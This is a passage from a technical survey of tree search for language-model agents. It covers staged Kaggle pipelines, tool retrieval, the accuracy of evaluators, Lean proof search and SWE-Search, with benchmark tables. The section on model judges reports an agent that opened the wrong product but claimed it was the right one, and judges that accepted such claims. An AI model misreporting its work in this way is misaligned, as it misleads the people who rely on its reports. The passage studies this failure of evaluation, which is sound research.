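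The tools work on large tables and trained models that do not fit in a prompt, so the agent names each result and later calls refer to it by name. In a search, each node stores only what its own call produced, and a branch can use everything stored between it and the root. The agent can therefore return to an earlier node without rerunning earlier calls, and a mistake in one branch cannot damage the data in another.

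Final results alone give a search over 20 or more calls very little guidance. A method called MCTS-Outcome rewards the agent only when it trains a model or produces a valid submission. MCTS-Shaped adds shaped rewards, which give credit for progress along the way. Chittepu and colleagues divided the work into ten stages:

1. Load the training data.
2. Load the test data.
3. Combine the two.
4. Remove all missing values.
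5. Prepare the features, which are the columns the model will learn from.
6. Separate the training and test data again.
7. Extract the training features and the values to predict.
8. Extract the test features.
9. Train a model.
10. Save the predictions.

Ordinary code checks whether a stage is complete, for example by looking for missing values in the stored table. The agent earns the reward for each stage only once per trajectory, and only after completing all earlier stages. The reward for training a model also depends on how well the model predicts data held back from training. A penalty of 0.1 per level discourages long detours. If a stage fails, the agent receives a short explanation, such as a list of columns that still contain text.

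### Solving one stage at a time

Hierarchical MCTS uses the same stages but runs a separate search for each. The agent sees only the tools for the current stage, a restriction called tool masking. When a search finds ways to complete its stage, the resulting nodes become starting points for the next search. If it finds none, the whole attempt ends without a solution.

If a 20-step task has five branches at every step, its full search tree has 5^20 end points. Splitting the task into four stages of five steps and solving each separately reduces the total to 4 × 5^5 = 12,500.

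Masking reduces the number of tools available in each stage. The library has 6 tools for loading data, 9 for cleaning it, 30 for preparing features, 10 for training models and 10 for evaluation and prediction, and some tools belong to more than one group. Suppose each of these five groups needs four calls. With all 61 tools available, there are about 69 million possible sequences of tool names across the five separate searches. Masking reduces this to about 840,000.

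The saving depends on committing to a result before knowing how it affects later stages. In the spaceship challenge, deleting a cabin-number column with many missing values would complete the cleaning stage just as well as filling in those values. But if the cabin's deck helps predict who vanished, later stages cannot recover that information. If the search kept only the result with the deleted column, it would lose the best route before training any model.

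Chittepu and colleagues therefore keep every solution found within a stage's depth limit instead of only the first. This protects some of the good routes but requires more searches. If each search in the 20-step example passed three solutions to the next stage, the four stages would need 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 searches, with 125,000 end points in total. A route that needs more steps than the stage allows would still be lost.

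### What the stages gained

The table shows the median across the 15 challenges.

| Method | GPT-4o, valid runs | GPT-4o, percentile | GPT-4.1-mini, valid runs | GPT-4.1-mini, percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.58 | 30% | 0 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.17 | 20% | 0 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 60% | 7.12 | 10% | 0 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 80% | 9.36 | 70% | 14.43 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 70% | 17.10 | 80% | 16.32 |

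The stages helped the weaker model much more reliably than the stronger one. With GPT-4.1-mini, hierarchical MCTS ranked above LATS in 12 challenges and tied in the other three. With GPT-4o, it ranked higher in only eight, lower in six and tied in one, so the result was much less decisive than the medians suggest.

The percentiles are also rough. To keep planning manageable, the benchmark uses only a sample of each competition's training data. It holds back part of that sample for testing because Kaggle hides the answers to its test data. In a challenge to predict the tempo of songs, both stage-based methods reached the 100th percentile with GPT-4.1-mini. When Chittepu and colleagues used the full data and submitted the predictions to Kaggle, MCTS-Shaped reached only the 5th percentile and hierarchical MCTS was near the bottom. The overall order still held across six challenges tested this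 way, with median percentiles of 20.80 for hierarchical MCTS, 18.32 for MCTS-Shaped and 0 for the other three methods.

The cost measurements cover five challenges with GPT-4.1-mini, for a total of 50 runs per method. The last two columns are calculated from the success rates reported for each challenge.

| Method | Cost of 50 runs | Valid runs | Cost per valid run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | $7.08 | 14 | $0.51 |
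| LATS | $75.02 | 11 | $6.82 |
| MCTS-Outcome | $12.86 | 10 | $1.29 |
| MCTS-Shaped | $18.59 | 30 | $0.62 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | $22.42 | 34 | $0.66 |

LATS cost more than ten times as much as ReAct and produced fewer valid runs. Its scores were too inconsistent to guide the search. In one failed run, a branch had already trained a model, but the search selected branches that had not reached that step.

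ReAct had the lowest cost per valid run, and three ReAct runs cost about as much as one run of hierarchical MCTS. If ReAct's failures were independent, at least one of three runs would be valid about 53% of the time, averaged over the five challenges, compared with 68% for one hierarchical run. Repeating ReAct would therefore narrow planning's lead but not eliminate it. Chittepu and colleagues did not run this comparison, and a valid submission can still make poor predictions.

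Tool masking was essential to hierarchical MCTS. Without it, the median share of valid runs on the five challenges fell from 80% to 30%, and the median percentile fell from 21.10 to 0. Only 12 of the 50 runs were valid, about the same as with ReAct. Dividing the task into stages was therefore not enough without masking. But masking is not the only solution, because MCTS-Shaped produced 30 valid runs with all 61 tools always available.

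### Limits of the approach

People designed the stages and rewards. A coding assistant assigned tools to the stages, and one of the researchers checked and corrected its choices. This is practical for Kaggle competitions, which nearly always follow the same order. It would be harder to do for an agent investigating a customer's late refund, because the useful stages may not be clear until the agent has looked at the records.

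The searches also used only the immediate reward, without rollouts, because simulating even three to five steps from each new node took too much computation across so many trials. Chittepu and colleagues therefore did not test whether looking further ahead would have helped. They describe the resulting method as best-first search with a UCT-style exploration bonus.

The experiments also left out the strongest models. They had a budget of $5,000, and GPT-5.2 would have cost about 4.4 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini for input and 8.8 times as much for output. The gains were less consistent with GPT-4o than with the smaller model, so they may not carry over to the models of late 2026.

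The most serious challenge to these planners comes from a simpler agent, ReAct-Code, which writes a complete program, runs it and uses the errors to revise it, up to ten times. On the six challenges with Kaggle's own data, it had a median of 90% valid runs and a median percentile of 32.51, and it ranked above every planner in all six. Code can do things the 61 tools do not allow, and the model may have seen solutions to these competitions during training. Even so, a company that lets its agent write code has little reason to choose one of these planners for this kind of task. The planners are more relevant where an agent may use only approved tools.

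Anthropic lets its models write a script that calls several tools and returns only the final result. To find which employees exceeded their travel budget, for example, the script can collect and add up more than 2,000 expenses without putting them in the model's context. In Anthropic's own tests on complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%. It also reduces the number of steps a search has to explore, because a script with 20 tool calls can be a single action.

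### Finding the tools first

With masking, someone must decide in advance which tools belong to each stage. With thousands of tools, an agent usually relies on retrieval instead, using a search program to find the tools whose descriptions best match a query. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, loading them only when needed reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests on large libraries, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%.

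An agent can retrieve tools before or after it makes a plan. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on 46,984 APIs. When retrieval comes first, the program searches with the user's own words and gives the model the five closest matches. When planning comes first, the model makes up descriptions of tools that would help, and the program searches for real tools that resemble them. The table shows the share of the APIs in a reference solution that each approach found.

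| Type of request | Retrieve, then plan | Plan, then retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Several tools from one category | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| Several tools from different categories | 16.0% | 17.2% |

Planning first helps when a request has several parts, because the model searches separately for each tool it invents. It can make the search worse when the user has almost named the right tool. For a request for programming memes from Reddit, the model invented a general Reddit tool, and the search missed an API called "Programming Memes Reddit". Planning first also roughly doubled the number of tokens used. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning only when the first search finds no close match, but they have not tested this rule.

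Both approaches missed most of the reference APIs. Some of the other APIs they retrieved may have worked just as well, as in ToolLLM, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the plans to check. The models chose at least 96% of their tools from those retrieved. A tree search would have the same limitation, since extra branches cannot use a tool that retrieval did not find.

One remedy is to retrieve tools repeatedly as the task develops. *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) turns retrieval into a series of planned queries, and *Lookahead-R* (2026) uses MCTS to plan retrieval within a limited budget. Repeated retrieval matters most when one tool's output reveals what the agent needs next. For example, an agent given a shipment number and asked when the refund was completed may have to look up the order, the return request, the internal review and the refund in turn. The original question barely resembles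 the descriptions of some of the tools the agent needs.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks of this kind and 1,665 tools. The agent can use only tools it has retrieved, and even the shortest solution takes at least five different calls. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks, but 11.36% when the benchmark blocked tools so that only the longest route remained. Agents had particular trouble when a blocked tool returned a plausible but useless answer instead of an error. Such answers would also be a problem for tree search, which needs some sign that a branch has failed before it can backtrack.

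In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026) combined repeated retrieval with limited branching in a method called BRIA. When several tools or data sources look suitable, the agent investigates each in a separate branch, compares the results, and adds only the useful branches to its context. They tested BRIA on a library of 1,897 tools, using 75 tasks from PlanBench-XL and 75 from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that connects agents to real services. They mainly compared it with MCP-Zero, which also retrieves tools as needed but tries them one after another.

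| Method | PlanBench-XL: GPT-6 Luna | PlanBench-XL: Gemini 3.8 Flash | PlanBench-XL: GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tools, retrieved once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 tools, retrieved once | 18.7% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| MCP-Zero | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| BRIA | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Only the necessary tools | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini and GLM solved every task without branching when they had only the necessary tools (last row), which shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the tools. BRIA solved at most five more tasks than MCP-Zero but used less than half as many input tokens. These scores are not comparable with GPT-5.4's, because Mazhar and colleagues also required the agent to call all the tools in the reference solution.

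BRIA's advantage was larger on MCP-Atlas, where it raised Gemini's score from 75.4 to 89.8 out of 100. In one task, the agent had to find a video-game purchase without knowing which of two databases held it. BRIA searched both, found nothing relevant in the movie database, and continued with the store's records. MCP-Zero found a purchase record without a game title and gave up. In the full benchmarks, BRIA branched on only 24.5% of PlanBench-XL tasks and 31.0% of MCP-Atlas tasks. Branching helped most when only some of the candidates were useful, and less when the task needed results from all of them.

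## How accurate must the evaluator be for search to pay?

Search is unusually sensitive to errors in its evaluator. It continues from the highest-scoring of many states, so it tends to pick states whose scores are too high.

Suppose an evaluator's scores for poor states follow a bell curve with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of 20 such scores averages about 0.68, and the highest of 100 about 0.78. A good state with an accurate score of 0.7 may lose to a poor one that scored too high by chance. The chance that at least one poor state scores above 0.7 is 2% for one state, 37% for 20 and 90% for 100, so a larger search budget can make the choice worse.

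Averaging several readings per state helps if their errors are independent. With 20 readings, as in Koh and colleagues' web search, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.03, and the highest of 100 poor states would score only about 0.48. But averaging cannot remove an error that the evaluator makes every time, such as scoring a full shopping cart as a completed purchase. MCTS can lower an inflated score by trying the branch again, but this takes more trials and works only if the later results are more reliable than the first score.

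### A deliberately degraded evaluator

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) started with a perfect evaluator and made it less accurate to measure how accurate an evaluator must be. CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, turned questions from the Spider and Bird collections into database queries (text-to-SQL) and wrote short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

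The experiments compared three methods. Re-ranking, a form of parallel sampling, generates five complete programs and takes the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It finishes each partial program in several ways and scores the results. The new step gets the highest of those scores, so one overrated program is enough to give a bad step a high score.

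The perfect evaluator, or oracle, compared each program's output with the correct output. To simulate 80% accuracy, Chen and colleagues replaced the score s with 1 − s in a random 20% of cases. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to overtake them. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it had to finish so many partial programs.

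Even with the perfect oracle, tree search had a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking only on Spider, where it solved 76.2% of the problems and re-ranking solved 71.0%. On Bird, tree search solved 29.3%, compared with 27.0% for re-ranking and 32.7% for iterative correction. Chen and colleagues found that in 12 of the 25 Bird problems that iterative correction solved and tree search did not, several partial programs had the same score and tree search picked the wrong one. This happened especially early on, because every step scored 0 until the search found a correct program, so the oracle could not guide it before then. The true reward on web tasks has the same limitation.

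Chen and colleagues then tested real models as evaluators. The table shows how often each one scored the correct program in a pair higher than the wrong one.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with results of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

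Only GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K clearly passed 90%, and it was too expensive to use in the full searches. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, tree search solved 56.2% of the Spider problems, fewer than the 62.3% that CodeLlama solved in a single greedy attempt.

Running the programs made the evaluators much more accurate. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird, it had given the higher score to a program that did not run. Chen and colleagues therefore gave programs that failed to run a score of 0 and showed the evaluator the output of the rest. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as an evaluator to 90.0% on Spider, but tree search still solved slightly fewer problems than re-ranking (66.0% compared with 67.0%).

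So 90% accuracy on a fixed set of programs does not guarantee that search will help, because a search keeps producing new programs and favors the ones the evaluator overrates. With their best evaluator for Spider, Chen and colleagues found 28 problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. In 17 of these, the evaluator gave a wrong program a higher score than a correct one. When a wrong partial program scored highly, the search explored little else. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct program.

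The 90% threshold also comes from short programs written by one weak model. It is a useful rough guide, but the threshold could be different for another model or a longer task.

### How well models judge finished agent runs

A web agent's run is harder to judge than a database query because the evidence may be spread across dozens of pages. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had actually failed. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so even people would barely reach the 90% mark on these tasks.

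The judges often accepted the agent's account of its own work. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent put the requested cereal in the cart and stopped, and the judge counted this as a purchase. A search with such an evaluator may select the branch with the most convincing explanation.

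Judges have improved since then. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, present a judge called the Universal Verifier. Its false-positive rate, the share of failed runs it accepts, is between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 22% for the earlier judge WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. For each criterion, it finds the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A separate check looks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the cart. The Universal Verifier agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It ran on GPT-5.2, while the earlier judges used older models, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the gains to the design.

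A false-positive rate of 8% can still be too high when successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the judge accepts 90% of the successes. If it also accepts 8% of the failures, 44% of the runs it accepts are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1%, only 9% are wrong. A search that stops at the first accepted run therefore needs a stricter judge for hard tasks than for easy ones.

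Results from other 2026 tests vary widely:

- In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers 16 computer applications, the judge agreed with people on 97.0% of runs. Of 480 runs it accepted, 475 were full successes and the other five were partial ones.
- *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested four model judges on 100 tool-use runs, of which 56 had failed. The strictest judge, Claude Sonnet, accepted two of the failures, while another accepted ten.
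- In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge matched the human verdict on only 95 of 120 tasks (79%). It often saw only part of a terminal window and had to guess the rest.
- *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two automated judges on 128 runs by a phone agent. One wrongly credited the agent with meeting 79 requirements, and the other with 188.

High agreement can also be misleading when most of the answers are the same. *AlphaDiana* (2026) had a model and two people mark which kinds of error occurred in an agent's runs. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time, but most errors are absent from most runs, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

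κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa was 0.538, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The judge in *CUA-Universe* had a kappa of 0.94, so its result is much stronger than the difference between 88% and 97% suggests.

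The best judges have passed 90% accuracy on finished runs in some computer environments, and GPT-4-Turbo had already done so on pairs of school mathematics solutions. On other computer tasks, recent judges remain well below 90%. Some of these figures measure how often a judge agrees with people about a finished run, while others measure how often it ranks the right program first, which is closer to what a search needs.

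### Scoring one step at a time

A tree search must also score unfinished runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) explains why this is harder than checking the final state. For each of perhaps hundreds of steps, the judge has to identify the subgoal, decide whether it was feasible at that point, and determine whether the agent made progress towards it.

One solution is to train a model specifically for this. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, collected about 40,000 comparisons between a good action and a worse one on the same web page. Their evaluator first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it then estimates the probability that each item is complete ("Yes") or under way ("In Progress"):

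r = (1/L) · Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)], summed over the L items on the checklist

If an action would certainly complete one of four items, start a second and leave the other two untouched, its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

Kim and colleagues tested whether evaluators could rank the right action first among five at every step of a task. On WebArena tasks, the larger, eight-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd did this for 85% of trajectories, and GPT-4o for 15%. On three sets of tasks from other websites, Web-Shepherd's rate fell to between 51% and 61%. The WebArena test had just 69 steps, and its scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trajectories of three or four steps each. At that length, 85% per trajectory is about 95% per step. If every step were equally difficult, the evaluator would rank all the right actions first in a 20-step task only about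 36% of the time.

The evaluator's quality also determined whether it helped an agent. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and took the one the evaluator scored highest, without backtracking.

| Evaluator | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, eight billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

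The table shows success rates on 165 WebArena tasks. GPT-4o-mini's scores lowered the stronger agent's success rate because they often overrode a better choice. Web-Shepherd raised the success rates of both agents and cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini. Dihan and colleagues later used a checklist like Web-Shepherd's in WebOperator to score actions before carrying them out.

Web-Shepherd still sometimes wrongly gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen would have shown the answer, and its checklist sometimes included a filter that the website did not have. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has a separate "neutral or exploratory" label for reasonable steps that do not directly advance the task. A search needs this distinction because it may otherwise discard a branch just before the branch produces a useful result.

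Evaluators of this kind now exist for software engineering and data analysis too, according to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026). But an evaluator that scores well at choosing between two actions can score much lower at choosing among several. A newer test in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) therefore measures both how often the evaluator ranks the right action above one alternative and how often it ranks it above all four. If an evaluator got 90% of the individual comparisons right and they were independent, it would rank the right action first only 66% of the time.

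Accurate step-by-step scoring over long tasks thus remains unproven. Without it, scores can be inconsistent, as LATS's were on 20-step machine-learning tasks. A better evaluator would not solve every task either, since Koh and colleagues' web search left more than half of its tasks unsolved even with the true reward.

### Proofs with an exact checker

Formal mathematics removes one part of the problem. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. A state consists of the facts available and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that changes the goals, for example by splitting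 a proof into cases.

A neural network with three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each suggested tactic, and the search discards any that fail. It also merges tactics that lead to the same state, which is easier here than on the web because Lean describes each state exactly. At each node, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

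Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

N is the number of visits, π is the probability the network gives to the tactic, and τ adjusts how strongly that probability counts. The weight c(s) grows slowly with the number of visits. If the proof seems to need T more steps, Q = γ^(T − 1), where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps from the end scores 0.81, and one ten steps away scores 0.39.

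Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need a proof. AlphaProof then works first on the part that looks hardest and uses that part's value for the whole node, since one unprovable part makes the rest useless. It keeps one tree for the entire attempt because, unlike a chess program, it never has to commit to a move.

When the search finds a proof, Lean checks the complete text again. If the evaluator rates a state too highly, the search can waste computation on it, but the system won't accept a false proof as a result. Extra attempts therefore don't increase the risk of a wrong answer.

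| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training and search, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training and search, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is an American university mathematics competition. Using 360 times as much search raised the share of problems solved by 10 to 12 percentage points. For the last two rows, the system generated many variants of each problem and trained on the ones it could prove or disprove. Lean's results are reliable enough to train on, so exact checking also improved the network that guides the search. This approach solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after two to three days of computation each. According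 to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, a newer system that also uses MCTS, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and two other systems solved all 12 of that year's Putnam problems.

The checker can confirm that each step so far is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. It cannot determine which unfinished proof is closest to success. For that, AlphaProof has to rely on the network's estimate of the remaining steps, which can be as wrong as any other evaluator's score.

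*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that solved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A language model writes proof sketches with gaps, then tries to fill the gaps. Cheaper models compare the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the results into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. It then uses a rule similar to UCT to choose which sketches to develop.

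The raters sometimes gave flawed sketches high ratings. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for unsolved problems, many had left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that merely restated the problem. Others relied on "known" results that the model had invented. Lean kept these sketches from being accepted as proofs, but only after they had used up search effort.

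A much simpler agent, which writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, also solved all nine problems. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of them and about half as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none. The comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it does not show which agent would solve more overall. It suggests that detailed error messages can make up for the lack of a good score.

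Exact checking also applies only to the statement written in Lean. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent first proved versions in which "density" had an unintended meaning. The researchers corrected the statements, and the agent solved the corrected versions.

### Software tests

Software tests are more reliable than a model's opinion but less reliable than a proof. They run the actual program, but on only some of its possible inputs. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong answer for 1900.

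More search makes such false successes more likely. LATS could write up to 40 programs for each coding problem. If all 40 were wrong and each had a 3% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one would pass is 70%. This calculation assumes that the programs pass or fail independently, which is unrealistic. Tests written by the same model add another risk, because they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task. Wei and colleagues' guide to tree search classifies test results as a reliable signal, which is reasonable when the tests are thorough.

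Tests can give partial credit, an advantage over a proof checker. A program that passes seven of ten tests is often closer to correct than one that passes two. But partial credit can mislead the search, as in the earlier example of the quick patch.

Programmed checks of computer tasks also lie in this middle ground. In *OpenComputer*, such checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, 18 more than the model judge, because they could inspect the application's data directly. The official checks in the web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied had a precision of 83.8%, better than any model judge, but recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes between genuine failures, correct results that the checker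 rejected, and impossible tasks. A rejected success harms a search because the program abandons a finished solution and uses the rest of its budget looking for another.

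## Does tree search beat simpler strategies on long software and research tasks?

Tree search is better suited to software work than to shopping on a live website, because an agent can restore its files exactly, for example with the version-control program git, and run its code to see whether a change worked.

Researchers have built two kinds of tree for such tasks. In one, each edge is a single action, such as searching the code or editing a function. A repair may take dozens of actions, and most nodes hold an unfinished change that can't be tested, so a language model has to score them. In the other, as in LATS's programming experiments, each node is a complete program that the system can run and score directly, and each edge is a revision. This tree is also shallower, because a revision of 20 lines counts as one step. But scoring each node requires a full run, which in machine learning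 may mean hours of training.

### SWE-Search

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied MCTS to single actions on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from SWE-bench. The agent can search the code, make a plan, edit files, and run or write tests, but it never sees the hidden tests that decide whether it has fixed the bug. Each node points to a git commit, so the program backtracks by loading the earlier version of the code.

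The evaluator is a language model that reads the whole trajectory and gives a score from −100 to 100 with an explanation. At first it gave low scores to useful steps, such as finding the right file, because they had not fixed anything yet. Its scoring improved when Antoniades and colleagues wrote separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits. When the program returns to a node, the agent reads the explanation of what went wrong last time. Without this explanation, the agent often repeated almost the same action. In one case, the agent stopped after its patch passed the tests it had run. The evaluator gave the patch a low score because those tests missed some cases. On the next attempt, the agent wrote the missing tests, which failed, and kept editing until it had fixed the bug.

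The selection rule adds two terms to UCT:

UCT(s, a) = V(s, a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α · e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ · √d

Here d is the node's depth. The third term favors nodes near the root, so the search tries several approaches early. The last term penalizes very long branches. In the main experiments, each node had at most three children and the search stopped after 100 iterations.

A search can end with several finished patches. Five copies of the model then debate for three rounds which of up to five patches is best, and a judge decides. When at least one patch was correct, the debate picked a correct one 84% of the time, compared with 73% for choosing the patch with the highest average value.

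| Model | Fixed without search | Fixed with search | Cost without search | Cost with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | $40.86 | $576.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | $9.90 | $52.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | $8.50 | $42.50 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | $3.66 | $18.37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | $9.00 | $45.00 |

All five models improved with search, by about five percentage points on average. Antoniades and colleagues report a relative gain of 23%, but they divided each gain by the new score. Dividing by the old score gives about 30%. Search cost around five times as much as a single run for four of the models and 14 times as much for GPT-4o. If these costs cover all 300 bugs, GPT-4o fixed 16 more of them for an extra $535, or about $33 per additional fix, compared with about 53 cents per fix without search.

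### Repeated sampling of whole solutions

For most of these models, one search cost as much as five attempts at every bug. Antoniades and colleagues compared the two approaches on every model except GPT-4o, which was too expensive.

| Model | Search, final answer | Search, any of five answers | Five separate runs, any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 22.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% |
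| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 21.0% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7% | 22.3% | 21.7% |

In the last two columns, a bug counts as fixed if any of the five patches is correct, which assumes a perfect way of choosing among them. By this measure the search fixed more bugs with every model, but its lead was only about one point with DeepSeek and less with Llama.

The experiment did not measure how many bugs five separate runs would fix if the same debate picked the final patch. If the debate again picked a correct patch 84% of the time when one was available, five runs would fix about 17% of the bugs, averaged over the four models. One run fixed 15% and the search fixed 20%. By this rough estimate, five separate runs would have achieved a little under half of the search's gain over one run.

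Repeated sampling remains popular for software because running the code helps to select a patch. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), several attempts by a smaller model often solve more problems than one attempt by a larger model. CodeMonkeys, a 2025 system, generates many candidate patches, then spends compute on selecting one, using tests it has written and a model that compares patches. *LatentSift* (2026) points out that SWE-Search spends compute on having a model score every node. *SWE-Replay* adds that overconfident models distort such scores, and that SWE-Search was built around an older kind of agent with fixed stages and does not transfer directly to modern ones.

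The field has also moved to harder tests. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro as the newer and harder benchmark, and SWE-Effi as a framework that penalizes agents for using too many tokens or too much time. SWE-Search achieved its gains with 2024 models that fixed less than a third of the bugs in an easier set. Those gains are weak evidence about whether search helps software agents in 2026, whose single attempts are much stronger.

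### AIDE and AIRA-dojo

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard. AIDE, an agent that long led this benchmark, searches a tree of complete Python scripts, each of which trains a model and writes out predictions. It drafts a few scripts, repairs those that crash, and then repeatedly makes one change to the best script so far. It scores scripts by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data, checks the predictions on the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth, and averages the results.

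In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated two parts of such an agent. The search policy chooses which script to continue from, and the operators are the prompts and procedures that draft, repair and improve scripts. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it always continues from the highest-scoring script. Their test environment, AIRA-dojo, let them change one part and keep the other. They used 22 of the competitions and gave each agent 24 hours and one GPU.

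The new operators prompt the model for simple solutions first and for more complex ones once a script has several children. When the model improves a script, the only earlier attempts in its context are those made from that same script, which encourages it to try something different. When it repairs a script, its context includes the whole chain of earlier repairs, to keep it from undoing and redoing the same fix. The prompts also include instructions to reason at more length, which doubled the model's output.

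| Operators | Search policy | Medal rate with DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's | Greedy | 39.8% |
| New | Greedy | 45.5% |
| New | MCTS | about 47% |

The paper reports a rise in medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. The new operators account for 5.7 points of the improvement and MCTS for about two. Even those two points are uncertain, because the greedy and MCTS versions won medals at about the same rate with OpenAI's o3.

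With AIDE's original operators, MCTS brought no real benefit at any of three exploration weights, and neither did an evolutionary search that combines pairs of scripts. This is probably because the model proposes much the same changes from every script, so it hardly matters which script the search selects. Li and Tao found the same lack of variety in other tree searches.

The surrounding software mattered more than either part. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of attempts in earlier published tests, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran their version of it in AIRA-dojo.

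In runs extended to 90 hours, the greedy and MCTS agents improved at a similar pace for about 50 hours. The MCTS agent then got worse, while the greedy agent reached about 53% before it declined too.

### Validation scores and test scores

These declines came from overfitting. During the search, the agent has only validation scores, calculated from the data it has, but the medal depends on separate test data. As with any imperfect evaluator, the highest of many validation scores often overstates how good the solution is. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation scores implied a steadily rising medal rate, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

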